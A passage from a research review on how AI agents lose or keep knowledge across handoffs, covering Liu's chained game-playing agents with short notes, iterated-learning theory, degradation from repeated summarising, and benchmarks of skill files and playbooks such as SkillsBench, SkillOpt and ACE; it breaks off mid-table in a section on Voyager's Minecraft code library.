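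In one of Liu's 56 game worlds, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how the player must set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has first made one further move. If the player takes too long, the game ends. The screen doesn't explain these rules, so the player has to infer them from what happens.

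Liu calls each game a life and scores it from 0 to 5 marks. Each life starts from a different situation, so a list of winning moves is almost useless to a successor, which needs to know the rules. The objects have made-up names, so a model cannot guess the rules from its training.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's 300-character statement of the rules and in 0.6% without any note. A low score therefore means that an agent lacks knowledge rather than the ability to act on it.

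The handoff loss is the difference in score between a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything, and a chain of eight agents that played one life each and passed on 300-character notes. The table gives average marks. For the chain and the single agent, these averages cover lives five to eight. The last column gives the life in which the single agent reached the score of the chain's eighth agent.

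| Model | One life, no note | Chain | Single agent | Share of learning lost | Equivalent life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

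GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gained 2.45 marks by remembering its earlier lives. Its chain gained 0.64 marks less, so 26% of the single agent's gain was lost. The chains still did much better than agents without a note, and on average their scores were still rising in the eighth life. Tessler's human chains had roughly kept pace with people who had unlimited lives, but Liu points out that the players in those chains could pass on a route through the game as well as its rules.

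The loss depended on how long a world took to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 marks in those that it solved after the fourth life or never. The weaker models lost most in worlds that the strongest models found easy. A better model therefore moves the handoff loss to harder problems rather than removing it. In the invoice example, an agent could easily pass on a trick it worked out in one Friday, but might fail to pass on a pattern that shows up only over several Fridays.

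### Where the knowledge disappears

The chain differs from the single agent in that a new agent takes over each time, the history shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer has seen only the previous note and its own life. Liu used two more chains to separate the effects of these differences. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier screens and actions instead of a note. In the other, each new agent still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record first.

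Let M be the single agent's score, F the score of the chain with the full record, C the score of the chain whose writers saw the record, and R the score of the ordinary chain. The handoff loss then splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part of the loss comes from changing the agent, the second from compressing the record once, and the third from compressing it repeatedly. Liu measured all three parts for three models, each on the ten worlds where that model's loss was largest.

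| Model | Changing the agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Handoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Replacing the agent with a fresh one did not reliably hurt performance, and GPT-6 Astra's fresh agents did slightly better. This makes sense for copies of one model, because the successor has a record of everything the earlier agents saw and did, and it interprets that record with the same weights. The record left out the earlier agents' reasoning, so the successor must have been able to redo whatever part of it mattered.

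Repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Writing each note from the full record recovered that share of the loss without making the note longer. Terra's share was lower partly because it was worse at summarising a full record.

These percentages may be too high for typical worlds, because Liu chose the worlds where the ordinary chain had fallen furthest behind, and some of those results were probably bad luck. On all 56 worlds, the same change recovered 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss. In real work, unlike in these games, a successor often inherits a half-finished product along with the note, so the sizes of the three parts may be different.

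Liu's explanation is that an agent can find some rules only by comparing several lives. The first writer leaves out a puzzling observation because nothing yet shows that it matters. When a later agent finds the evidence that would explain it, the observation is no longer in the notes. A writer with the full record can connect the two.

The tests with longer notes fit this explanation. On GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, its ordinary chain scored 1.65 marks with 300-character notes, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, probably because longer notes had room for raw observations. When the writer could read the record, 1,500-character notes worked no better than 300-character ones. Changing the instructions helped little. Liu asked writers to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open. Neither instruction helped nearly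 as much as access to the full record.

### Summarising once and summarising repeatedly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found a similar difference with grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI family. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory and had it write general lessons from correct solutions. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions together, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated them after each puzzle. Since the solutions were correct in both cases, the drop came from the way the model rewrote its lessons.

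The drop from 100% probably overstates the damage, because a model will not always repeat a success that was partly luck. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a more reliable comparison. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them per attempt without a memory, and 38.5% after updating a memory for ten rounds.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues let agents decide what to revise or delete in their memory. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% without a memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%, which was worse than having no memory. The peaks are the best of several measurements, so part of each decline may be chance.

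Keeping every raw record is a safer default, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider it a permanent solution. The record grows with every task, and an agent eventually needs general lessons it can apply to new problems. A firm could keep the records in cheap storage and write new summaries from them only occasionally, though each would require more reading than the last.

### The arithmetic of retention

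Liu also checked which of a world's facts appeared in each note. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was correct in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time, because each agent also learned something from its own life.

If x is the share of facts that a note states correctly, the share in the next note should be

0.89x + 0.14(1 − x) = 0.14 + 0.75x

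The share of facts in the notes stops changing when gains equal losses, at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. Each handoff closes a quarter of the remaining gap to that level. The first notes contained 30% of the facts, so the formula predicts 48% in the fifth note and 53% in the eighth. Liu found that the share reached 50% by the fifth note and stayed there.

The real notes improved a little faster than the formula predicts and levelled off a little lower, probably because some facts are harder than others. The easy ones enter the notes early, leaving the hard ones, so the true rate of gain falls below 14%. In worlds like the one with dials and lamps, GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes contained only 17% of the facts.

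The plateau depends on the ratio between the rates of gain and loss. Halving the rate of loss from 11% to 5.5% would raise the plateau to 72%, as would doubling the rate of gain from 14% to 28%. Even if the notes never lost a fact, the eighth would contain only about 76% of the facts, because the notes gain new ones slowly. On the 12 worlds where Liu had graded both kinds of notes, letting GPT-6.1 Sol read the full record doubled the rate at which missing facts appeared, from 8% to 16%.

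About 6% of the facts in GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes were wrong, and when a fact was wrong in one note, it was wrong again in the next 60% of the time.

### Why a chain drifts toward what its members expect

The same formula appears in the theory of iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains in which each person learns a language from sentences the previous person produced. With two languages, the long-run share of people who speak each one depends on the rates at which learners switch between them, just as the share of correct facts depends on the rates of gain and loss.

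Griffiths and Kalish then asked what determines those rates. They assumed that each learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing any sentences. The learner updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a prior with evidence, and then picks a language at random using the updated probabilities. If every learner has the same prior and any language can eventually give way to any other, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches its prior probability over successive learners, whatever language the first person spoke.

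This happens because the original evidence enters the chain once, while the prior affects every step. Suppose an agent knows that the old accounting program records refunds as positive numbers, but the model's prior gives this a probability of only 20%. Each agent leaves a single clue, which has a 90% chance of matching what that agent believes, and its successor never looks at an invoice. The chance that a successor believes the truth is 63% after one handoff, 32% after three and 23% after five. With more handoffs, it approaches the prior of 20%.

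Leaving more clues at each handoff slows this decline but doesn't change where it ends. However, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that a chain can preserve the original information indefinitely if the teaching sessions keep getting slightly longer.

People show a similar drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which each person learned the relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within one to four generations, the answers settled on an upward-sloping straight line, whatever relationship the researchers had started with.

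Language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites evidence that learners who don't follow Bayes' rule can drift in the same way, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough. If learners always choose the most probable language instead of choosing at random, the amount of information passed on affects the outcome as well as how quickly they reach it.

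A more important difference is that Liu's agents saw the world for themselves. Griffiths and Aaron Beppu studied that case using mathematics and experiments with people. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu, 2009) reports that watching the previous learner's behaviour was not enough for knowledge to accumulate, but that it did accumulate when learners could tell each other how plausible different explanations were.

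That suggests agents should write down their doubts and alternatives, but Liu's results are discouraging. When GPT-6.1 Sol had 1,500 characters for its note and instructions to mark what it had verified and record what it could not explain, its chain scored 3.49 marks, compared with 3.83 when it wrote an ordinary note of the same length. An agent may be unable to say how plausible a rule is before it has thought of the rule.

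### Thirty rewrites of an expert's skill file

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, tested whether a model's rewrites drift toward its prior. They gave six models skill files written by experts and told them to identify problems and improve the files. The models received no tasks, test results or comments. They rewrote the files for thirty rounds, with each new version replacing the old one. Each model then used its own rewritten files to do the tasks.

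On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite of the skill file, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as without a skill file. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved without one.

Guo and colleagues measured each model's prior by having it write ten skill files on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They divided the expert's file into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and counted an item as outside the prior if none of the model's ten files contained it. Across three sets of tasks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten files. An AI judge decided which items had survived, and a second model judging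 a sample found a similarly large gap.

With repeated rewriting, the expert's text moved only about halfway toward what the model would have written alone and then stopped, while its usefulness kept declining. On a scale where 1 is the typical distance between two of the model's own files, the average distance to those files was 1.37 for the expert's original, 1.19 by the fifth round of rewriting, and 1.22 after thirty rounds.

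Fidelity also changed along the chain. On SkillsBench, the first rewrite removed about half of the items outside the prior. The next 29 rewrites reduced the share that survived from about 50% to 19%, which is equivalent to retaining 97% each time. Measuring only one rewrite would therefore give a misleading estimate of the total loss, too high if it was the first and too low if it was a late one.

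This content rarely came back once it was lost. Only 6% of the items outside the prior that disappeared in the first rewrite were present after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. Liu's agents could rediscover a missing fact by playing, but these models had no tasks that would let them relearn what the expert knew. Two of them could search the web, which may have helped a little. When Guo and colleagues turned search off for one model on the medical questions, its loss grew from 4.3 to 7.0 points.

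### Putting the lost knowledge back

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the missing items had caused the lower scores. They took the files from the thirtieth round, removed passages that conflicted with the lost items, and restored different groups of items. The table shows the average pass rate on SkillsBench.

| Version of the skill files | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
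| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| Lost items within the prior restored | 30.1% |
| Lost items outside the prior restored | 34.5% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% |

Restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 points, twice as much as restoring the others. But the models had also lost more of these items. The published loss rates imply that roughly 1.8 times as many were restored, which could explain part of the difference.

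In a second test, Guo and colleagues controlled for quantity by deleting the same number of words from the original files, either from items outside the prior or from other items. Across two models, deleting items outside the prior lowered the pass rate by an average of 4.6 points, while deleting other items raised it by 0.6. For one of the models, the gap between the two deletions was only 2.3 points, or two of the 87 tasks, so this test is weak on its own. Together, the two tests are good evidence that losing the expert's less predictable knowledge caused much of the decline.

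Agents may also overlook such knowledge while it is still in the file. Guo and colleagues kept the expert's wording but marked the items outside the prior and added a note telling the agent to follow them closely. The average pass rate rose by 4.8 points.

The experiment had no verifier to reject bad rewrites, so it does not show how skill files change when there is one. It is like a firm letting an agent tidy its invoice guide every night without trying the new version on an invoice. Testing each new version would probably stop many of the harmful changes, but it could still miss the loss of advice that no test case needed.

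### Retold news and edited documents

Models also drop details when they retell ordinary text. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) put a short news story through a chain of 100 retellings by Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated the chain 100 times. On average, about 34% of 26 facts and details from the story survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, after which the text was fairly stable.

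The name of the city survived in every chain, but expressions of doubt usually disappeared after one or two retellings. In a separate test, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text that ranged from very hesitant to extremely confident, and all ten ended up moderately confident. If the same happens to agents' notes, a successor may be unable to tell a guess from a result that an earlier agent had checked.

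Some of the loss in the news story was intended, because the instructions asked the model to share only the important parts. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested tasks in which no content should be lost. It gave 19 models pairs of edits that cancelled each other out, such as splitting a ledger into categories and then merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models, all from early 2026, had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, though newer models may do better.

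Python programs were the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. Agents that store tested scripts may therefore lose less through editing than agents that store written advice. Laban and colleagues also found that results after two edits poorly predicted results after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 they scored 48% and 64%, respectively.

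### Passing on an invented language

Agents can pass on something far from a model's prior if a newcomer sees how others use it. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) paired an agent that could see a fictional alien's symptoms with one that had the instructions for treating it. A strict limit on message length led some teams to invent their own codes. One team shortened an instruction about sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces to "TONE6lg12 bell-ring".

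After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent that observed the alien. The newcomer could read messages and actions from up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the team had agreed on its code. Teams did better the more rounds the newcomer had read, though some codes were much easier to pick up than others. One team succeeded 97% of the time with a newcomer, compared with 85% when the original pair continued. Another succeeded 55% of the time with a newcomer, compared with 94% for the original pair.

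Newcomers could also ask what an unfamiliar symbol meant, which an agent reading a file cannot do. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, never developed a code of its own, but in some runs it partly learned one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented. A store of artifacts might therefore give a weaker model abilities it could not have developed alone.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that current models have the basic ingredients of cumulative culture. Their experiment replaced only one agent in each team, so it did not test whether a code would survive or improve over many successive replacements.

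## Benchmarks of agents that keep notes, examples and skill files

In the thirty-round rewriting experiment, the models had no new tasks to learn from and no tests to reject bad changes. Agents doing real work usually have at least one of these. Several benchmarks measure how much notes, solved examples and skill files help when agents have new tasks or tests, though few follow an agent long enough to show whether the gains continue.

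### Skill files written by experts

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench from 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on each task, three times with human-written skill files and three times without. Test programs decided whether each attempt passed. All 18 combinations did better with the files, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, and the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

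The files helped most when the models lacked specific know-how. One task asked the agent to find places at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without a file, agents improvised statistical methods, and 1.9% of attempts passed. When agents were given a file that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and explained how to run it, 68.5% passed. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think the models had already learned more about those two subjects in training.

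A typical skill file would probably help less than this, because Li and colleagues chose high-quality files and rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. On their 12-point quality scale, the benchmark's files averaged 10.1, while files in public collections averaged 6.2.

### Skill files written in advance

Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skill files. In one session, an agent read the task and could look around the working folder, but was told not to solve the task. It wrote theski​ll files, and an agent then attempted the task in a fresh session with those files. The table shows the pass rates in percent.

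| Model and harness | No files | Self-written files | Expert files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Li and colleagues read the records of a few runs with unusually large differences between conditions to find out why the self-written files lowered scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points. In ten of the twelve runs they audited in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the files, so the files' content cannot explain those results. In Claude Code, writing the files and solving the task took place in one trial, so the writing could use up the time for the task. On one task, the agent had converted a file correctly but left the result in a temporary folder, and it was still writing its skill file when the trial ended.

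Some files also contained mistakes stated as certain. For a task about a 3D scan, one self-written file gave millimetres as the unit of measurement. The solver ran the accompanying script without checking it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert's file included a warning against this assumption. The grading was also open to question, because the maintainers changed the test ten days after these runs to accept millimetres as well.

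Even the clearest success is poor evidence that the agent can write good skills. The agent had inspected the working folder and listed the exact parts of a web page to fix and the labels the test would check, so what it wrote was closer to an answer key for one task than to a reusable procedure.

The test is a poor measure of learning from experience because the agents were instructed to write their files instead of solving the task. They had to rely mainly on what they already knew or could see in the folder.

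*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same benchmark but let the agents that wrote the skill files search documentation, code collections and the web. The agents then built their own tests from facts they had found and revised the files for up to three rounds. The pass rate rose from 25.5% to 43.6% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 25.0% to 42.1% with GPT-5.2, close to the 44.5% and 44.8% that the two models reached with expert files.

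Files that the models wrote in one go, without searching or testing, lowered Opus 4.6's pass rate by 1.6 points but raised GPT-5.2's by 7.2, so self-written files are not always harmful. OpenSkill built a separate set of files for each task and took much of their content from outside sources. Its success shows that agents can prepare well for a task without an expert's help, but it does not show that a library becomes more useful as it grows.

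### A hundred tasks in a row

*ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 tasks in each of five subjects: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks within each subject generally get harder. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can create or revise skill files before the next one. For comparison, the same model does every task with its memory wiped.

Researchers tested three models in five subjects, comparing agents that kept their experience with versions that did not. The agents that kept it scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons when every task counted, and in 14 when only tasks with valid answers from both versions counted. Across all tasks, the average score rose from about 44 to 51 out of 100.

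However, these agents kept both their skill files and the history of earlier tasks, including the feedback. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers ran the same sequences with agents that had the history but could not create or change skills. Across two models and three subjects, the average score was 46.9 with no memory, 58.5 with history alone, and 58.2 with history and skill files, so maintaining skill files brought no average improvement over history alone.

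The files did affect which tasks the agents got right. On questions with one exact answer, agents with skill files did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, which an AI judge marked, agents with history alone did better in five of the six. A written procedure may help an agent produce a precise output but discourage it from trying another approach.

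Some of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on healthcare questions with one exact answer rose from 32 to 86, with or without skill files. The averages also combine early and late tasks, so they cannot show whether the advantage grew over the task sequence.

An agent that had done ten thousand tasks could not fit its whole history into its context window, so skill files might help it more than they did here.

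### Stores of solved examples

An agent can also save its successful solutions and, before starting a new task, read those from the most similar past tasks. This resembles curating training data, except that the examples go into the context and the weights don't change. If an agent solves a certain kind of problem only one time in five, it can save the lucky success and use it as a demonstration the next time.

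The value of stored examples depends heavily on the verifier that filters them. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and saves every attempt, only 40% of its examples are correct. If a verifier accepts every correct solution and one in ten of the wrong ones, the agent saves 40 correct examples and six wrong ones, so 87% are correct. Keeping the examples in their original wording avoids the losses from repeated summarising.

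The history in *ContinualSkillBench* is nearly unfiltered, since it includes failures as well as successes. It still produced all of the average gain, perhaps because the agent could tell from the feedback which attempts had failed.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that correct examples without such lessons helped less. They filled the context of DeepSeek-V3.1 with demonstrations from the training set of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The average score rose only from 42.4 to 46.0. On two financial benchmarks, it rose from 69.1 to 69.6. These demonstrations came with the benchmarks, so the result may not hold for solutions an agent finds itself.

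### A playbook that grows by small additions

ACE, the method Zhang and colleagues tested, stores lessons in a playbook. Each entry contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, with counters for how often it has helped or misled the agent. An entry for the invoice agent might be that the old program records refunds as positive numbers.

One copy of the model attempts a task and marks which playbook entries were useful. A second reviews the attempt and draws lessons from it, and a third turns those lessons into short new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. All three roles use the same model, so the lessons don't come from a stronger one.

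On AppWorld, the playbook raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4 when the reviewer could see the correct answers to the training tasks. Without those answers, the score still reached 57.2, because the agent could see whether its code had run successfully. The playbook raised the score by several times as much as the demonstrations did.

Small additions also protect the playbook from a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. In an earlier system, the model rewrote all its notes after each task. At one step the notes had 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it achieved without notes. This is a single case, but it fits the losses from repeated rewriting in other experiments.

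### Keeping only the edits that pass a test

ACE adds entries without first testing whether the new playbook works better. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test. A frozen model does a batch of training tasks with the current skill file. A second model reads the results and proposes a limited number of additions, deletions and replacements. The frozen model then tries the edited file on a separate set of tasks, and the edited file is kept only if it scores higher than the current one. The second model also receives the failed edits, so it can avoid proposing them again.

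Yang and colleagues tested the final files on further tasks from six benchmarks covering spreadsheets, documents, mathematics and other work. The table gives averages calculated from their results for GPT-5.5 in direct chat.

| Skill file | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 58.8 |
| Written once by a model | 66.5 |
| Written by people | 73.7 |
| Edited by SkillOpt | 82.3 |

SkillOpt matched or beat every competing method in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. Its skill files also worked in other settings. For example, a spreadsheet skill developed in Codex raised the score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8, slightly more than a skill developed in Claude Code did.

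These results are strong, but SkillOpt needs many similar tasks with reliable scores. It also uses a frontier model to propose the edits, so when the frozen model is much smaller, some of the improvement may come from the frontier model's knowledge.

The test for accepting edits also has a weakness, because scores vary by chance. *SAGE* (2026) criticises SkillOpt for treating a noisy score as exact. Suppose the test has 50 tasks and the agent has a 60% chance of passing each one. An edit with no effect would outscore the old version about 46% of the time. If the system then requires later edits to beat that lucky score, it may reject some that help.

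*SAGE* instead compares the two versions task by task and accepts an edit only if the improvement is unlikely to be luck, so it can reject edits that help. Suppose an edit fixes five of 50 tasks and breaks one, raising the score by eight points. If the edit had no real effect, chance would still produce a result at least that good on those six tasks 11% of the time, so a test with the usual 5% threshold would reject it. Progress can therefore stop when the remaining improvements are too small for the test to detect, even if the model could still make them. Using more tasks would help, but it would cost more to run.

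Many systems have no such check. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares several methods for improving skills, one of which saves any new document that isn't empty and differs from the old one. A stricter method requires a higher average score and limits how many individual cases may get worse. This limit matters to a firm whose agent must not start failing on invoices it used to handle.

### Working out what went wrong

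*Memento-Skills* uses the outcome of each task to maintain a library of skills. When a task arrives, the system retrieves a suitable skill or writes a new one. The skill's usefulness score goes up if the task succeeds, and the agent revises the files in the skill's folder if it fails.

A failure doesn't show whether the skill was wrong or the agent ignored it, so this process can damage a good skill. The benefit also seems to vary greatly between models. In Yan and colleagues' SkillsBench comparison, a method from the Memento family raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 25.5% to 30.1% but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 25.0% to 15.6%.

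*SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) tries to separate faults in a skill from mistakes by the agent using it. The system runs a task with and without the skill, and an AI judge decides which result is better. The system also checks whether the skill applies to the right tasks, whether the agent followed each rule, and whether the skill covers other reasonable ways to do the work. For example, if the agent used the wrong shade of yellow, SkillAxe makes the rule more specific if it just said "yellow", but leaves it alone if it gave an exact colour code.

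This process needs no correct answers or test programs, which would make it useful for work that is hard to score. The evidence that it improves results is mixed. On 77 SkillsBench tasks, one round of revision raised the pass rate from 32.5% with the original self-written files to 41.6%. But the average score, which includes partial credit, rose only from 25.8% to 27.3%, and each figure has a margin of error of more than eight points. Agents with the revised files produced gradable results on many more tasks, but those results were no more likely to pass than those of agents without files.

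In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues used SkillAxe to build a skill library from an Excel agent's work on 200 spreadsheet tasks, then tested it on 50 others. The pass rate rose from 16% without a library to 52% with it. A library that SkillAxe had not revised also reached 52%, but it contained 69 skills instead of 22. In this case, SkillAxe made the library smaller but not more effective.

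### Whether the gains continue

SkillOpt made its gains with very few edits. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* announcement reports that the developers' test rejected most proposed edits, and that the final files in six case studies contained only one to four accepted ones. On OfficeQA, a benchmark about documents, a single edit produced the whole 39-point gain, which looks more like a one-off improvement than accumulation.

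Like *Memento-Skills*, ACE improved most early on and then slowed. One pass through the AppWorld training tasks raised its average score from 42.4 to 56.8, and allowing up to five passes raised it only another 2.6 points, to 59.4. SkillAxe made only one round of revisions on SkillsBench, too few to show whether its gains would also slow.

The design of these experiments made shrinking gains likely. Each agent practised on a limited set of similar tasks, and some scores came close to the maximum, such as the 95.5% GPT-5.5 reached with SkillOpt on one benchmark. ACE's later passes also repeated earlier tasks, so they do not show how much the agent would have learned from new ones.

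For gains to compound, an agent would have to get better at improving its own notes. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this in an ACE-style system. Hu gave the component that updates the system's playbook its own memory, so that it could learn from one task to the next how to write better updates. Neither of two versions reliably outperformed the corresponding system without that memory. In a test with a smaller model, one version wrote a much larger playbook and did worse.

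SkillOpt provides some evidence in the other direction. Its second model keeps notes on which kinds of edit have helped. When the developers removed both these notes and a slower update that compares the skill over longer periods, the score on a spreadsheet benchmark fell from 77.5 to 55.0. Because they removed the two together, and the slower update also adds advice to the skill itself, the drop doesn't show how much the notes contributed or whether they made later improvements come faster.

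### The cost of longer files

Skill files can keep growing after scores have levelled off. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin et al., 2026) measured the length of skill files as agents revised them. By the fifth round, the files for three benchmarks were 5.6, 3.1 and 6.7 times their original length, or about five times on average. In a longer experiment on the mathematics benchmark, files grew to between 2.5 and 3.7 times their original length over 16 rounds, so the rate of growth varies.

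The SkillOpt paper describes its files as compact, with a median of about 920 tokens. Bai and colleagues used SkillOpt to produce the files they compressed, but the two papers don't contradict each other, because a very short file can grow fivefold and still be short.

Much of the added text was repetition. An agent might add the same warning to the introduction, several branches of a procedure and an example. SkillZip states a shared rule once and keeps the exceptions separate. Across three models and three benchmarks, it shortened the files by 31% on average, and the average score went from 57.0 to 57.7.

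The agent reads this text every time it loads the skill. If a firm's invoice guide grew from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the agent would read another 40 million tokens when converting 10,000 batches. Providers can reuse the processing of text that many requests share, and Zhang and colleagues found that this cut the input cost of their long playbooks by about 83%.

A long skill file may not help an agent much, even if reading it uses few resources. In SkillsBench, skills raised scores by only 0.7 points on tasks with the longest files, compared with 21.5 points on tasks with standard-length files. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, while those with fewer gained 18 to 19. These groups contained different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest files, so length may not have caused the difference. But SkillsBench also examined tasks on which skills did harm, and found that some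 files had led agents to follow an elaborate procedure when a simpler one would have worked.

Agents may also leave most of a library unread. In the Excel experiment, the agent could see a list of skills and open any of them. It did so 20% of the time with the 69-skill library and 35.8% of the time with the 22-skill one. If these figures refer to tasks, the agent opened a skill from the larger library on about ten of the 50 tasks, yet it solved 18 more tasks than it had without a library. In that case, the skills it opened cannot account for all of the gain. The names and descriptions in the list may have been useful hints, or something else may have differed between the runs.

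### Feedback, recurring tasks and pruning

ACE's gains on the financial benchmarks depended on the quality of feedback. When the agent updated its playbook after each test question, its average score rose from 69.1 to 76.6 if it was given the correct answers, but only to 72.9 if it wasn't. Without the answers, its score on the harder-to-check task, labelling figures in financial documents, fell from 70.7 to 67.3. An older system that kept similar notes averaged 65.4 without the answers, which was worse than having no notes at all. An agent that can't tell which attempts succeeded can fill its notes with bad advice.

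The agent also needs to meet similar problems again. AppWorld's tasks are related and use the same apps, and *ContinualSkillBench* arranges its tasks so that later ones need skills from earlier ones. Hu tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools and tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that kept no playbook.

The lack of recurring problems may not be the only reason. Hu audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed and found flaws in the benchmark in every one. In 35 of them, the agent had also made mistakes. These tasks were not a random sample, so the audit does not show how common such flaws are. But an agent that treats every failure as its own mistake could learn to avoid correct methods.

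Compressing skill files becomes important as updates accumulate. When Bai and colleagues compressed skills after every update, the files grew to only 1.6 to 1.9 times their original length over 16 rounds, and final accuracy was as good as or slightly better than without compression. Waiting until round eight to start compressing was less effective. With one model, the file ended at 2.6 times its original length, compared with 1.9 times when compression began in the first round.

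A firm that prunes entries by recent usefulness alone may delete rules it will need later. A rule about year-end refunds may go unused for eleven months, and a test on ordinary invoices wouldn't show its value. SkillZip tries to preserve every distinct requirement, however rarely the agent needs it. This protects unusual rules but also keeps mistaken ones, so a store still needs a verifier to find them.

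## Experiments with code libraries and agents that rewrite their own software

An agent can run a program before saving it, and so catch some mistakes that would go unnoticed in written advice. New programs can also call earlier ones, so each one may make the next easier to write. The first experiments used agents that collected programs in a library, and later ones used agents that edited the code of their own harness.

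### Voyager's Minecraft skills

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an early library of this kind for the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into increasingly advanced tools. The frozen model was OpenAI's GPT-4. One copy chose the next task, based on what the character was carrying and had already done. Another wrote a program for the task. The harness ran the program and returned any errors or game messages, such as a message that the character needed two more planks. A third copy judged whether the task was complete, and if it was, the harness saved the program to the library. If the task was still incomplete after four rounds, the agent moved on to another.

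The harness indexed each program by a description of its purpose. For a new task, it retrieved the five programs that best matched the plan and the state of the game, so GPT-4 could build on them. The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as competing agents.

To test whether the library was useful elsewhere, Wang and colleagues put the character, without any possessions, in a new world and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. The table shows the average number of rounds per successful attempt.

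| Task | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 |
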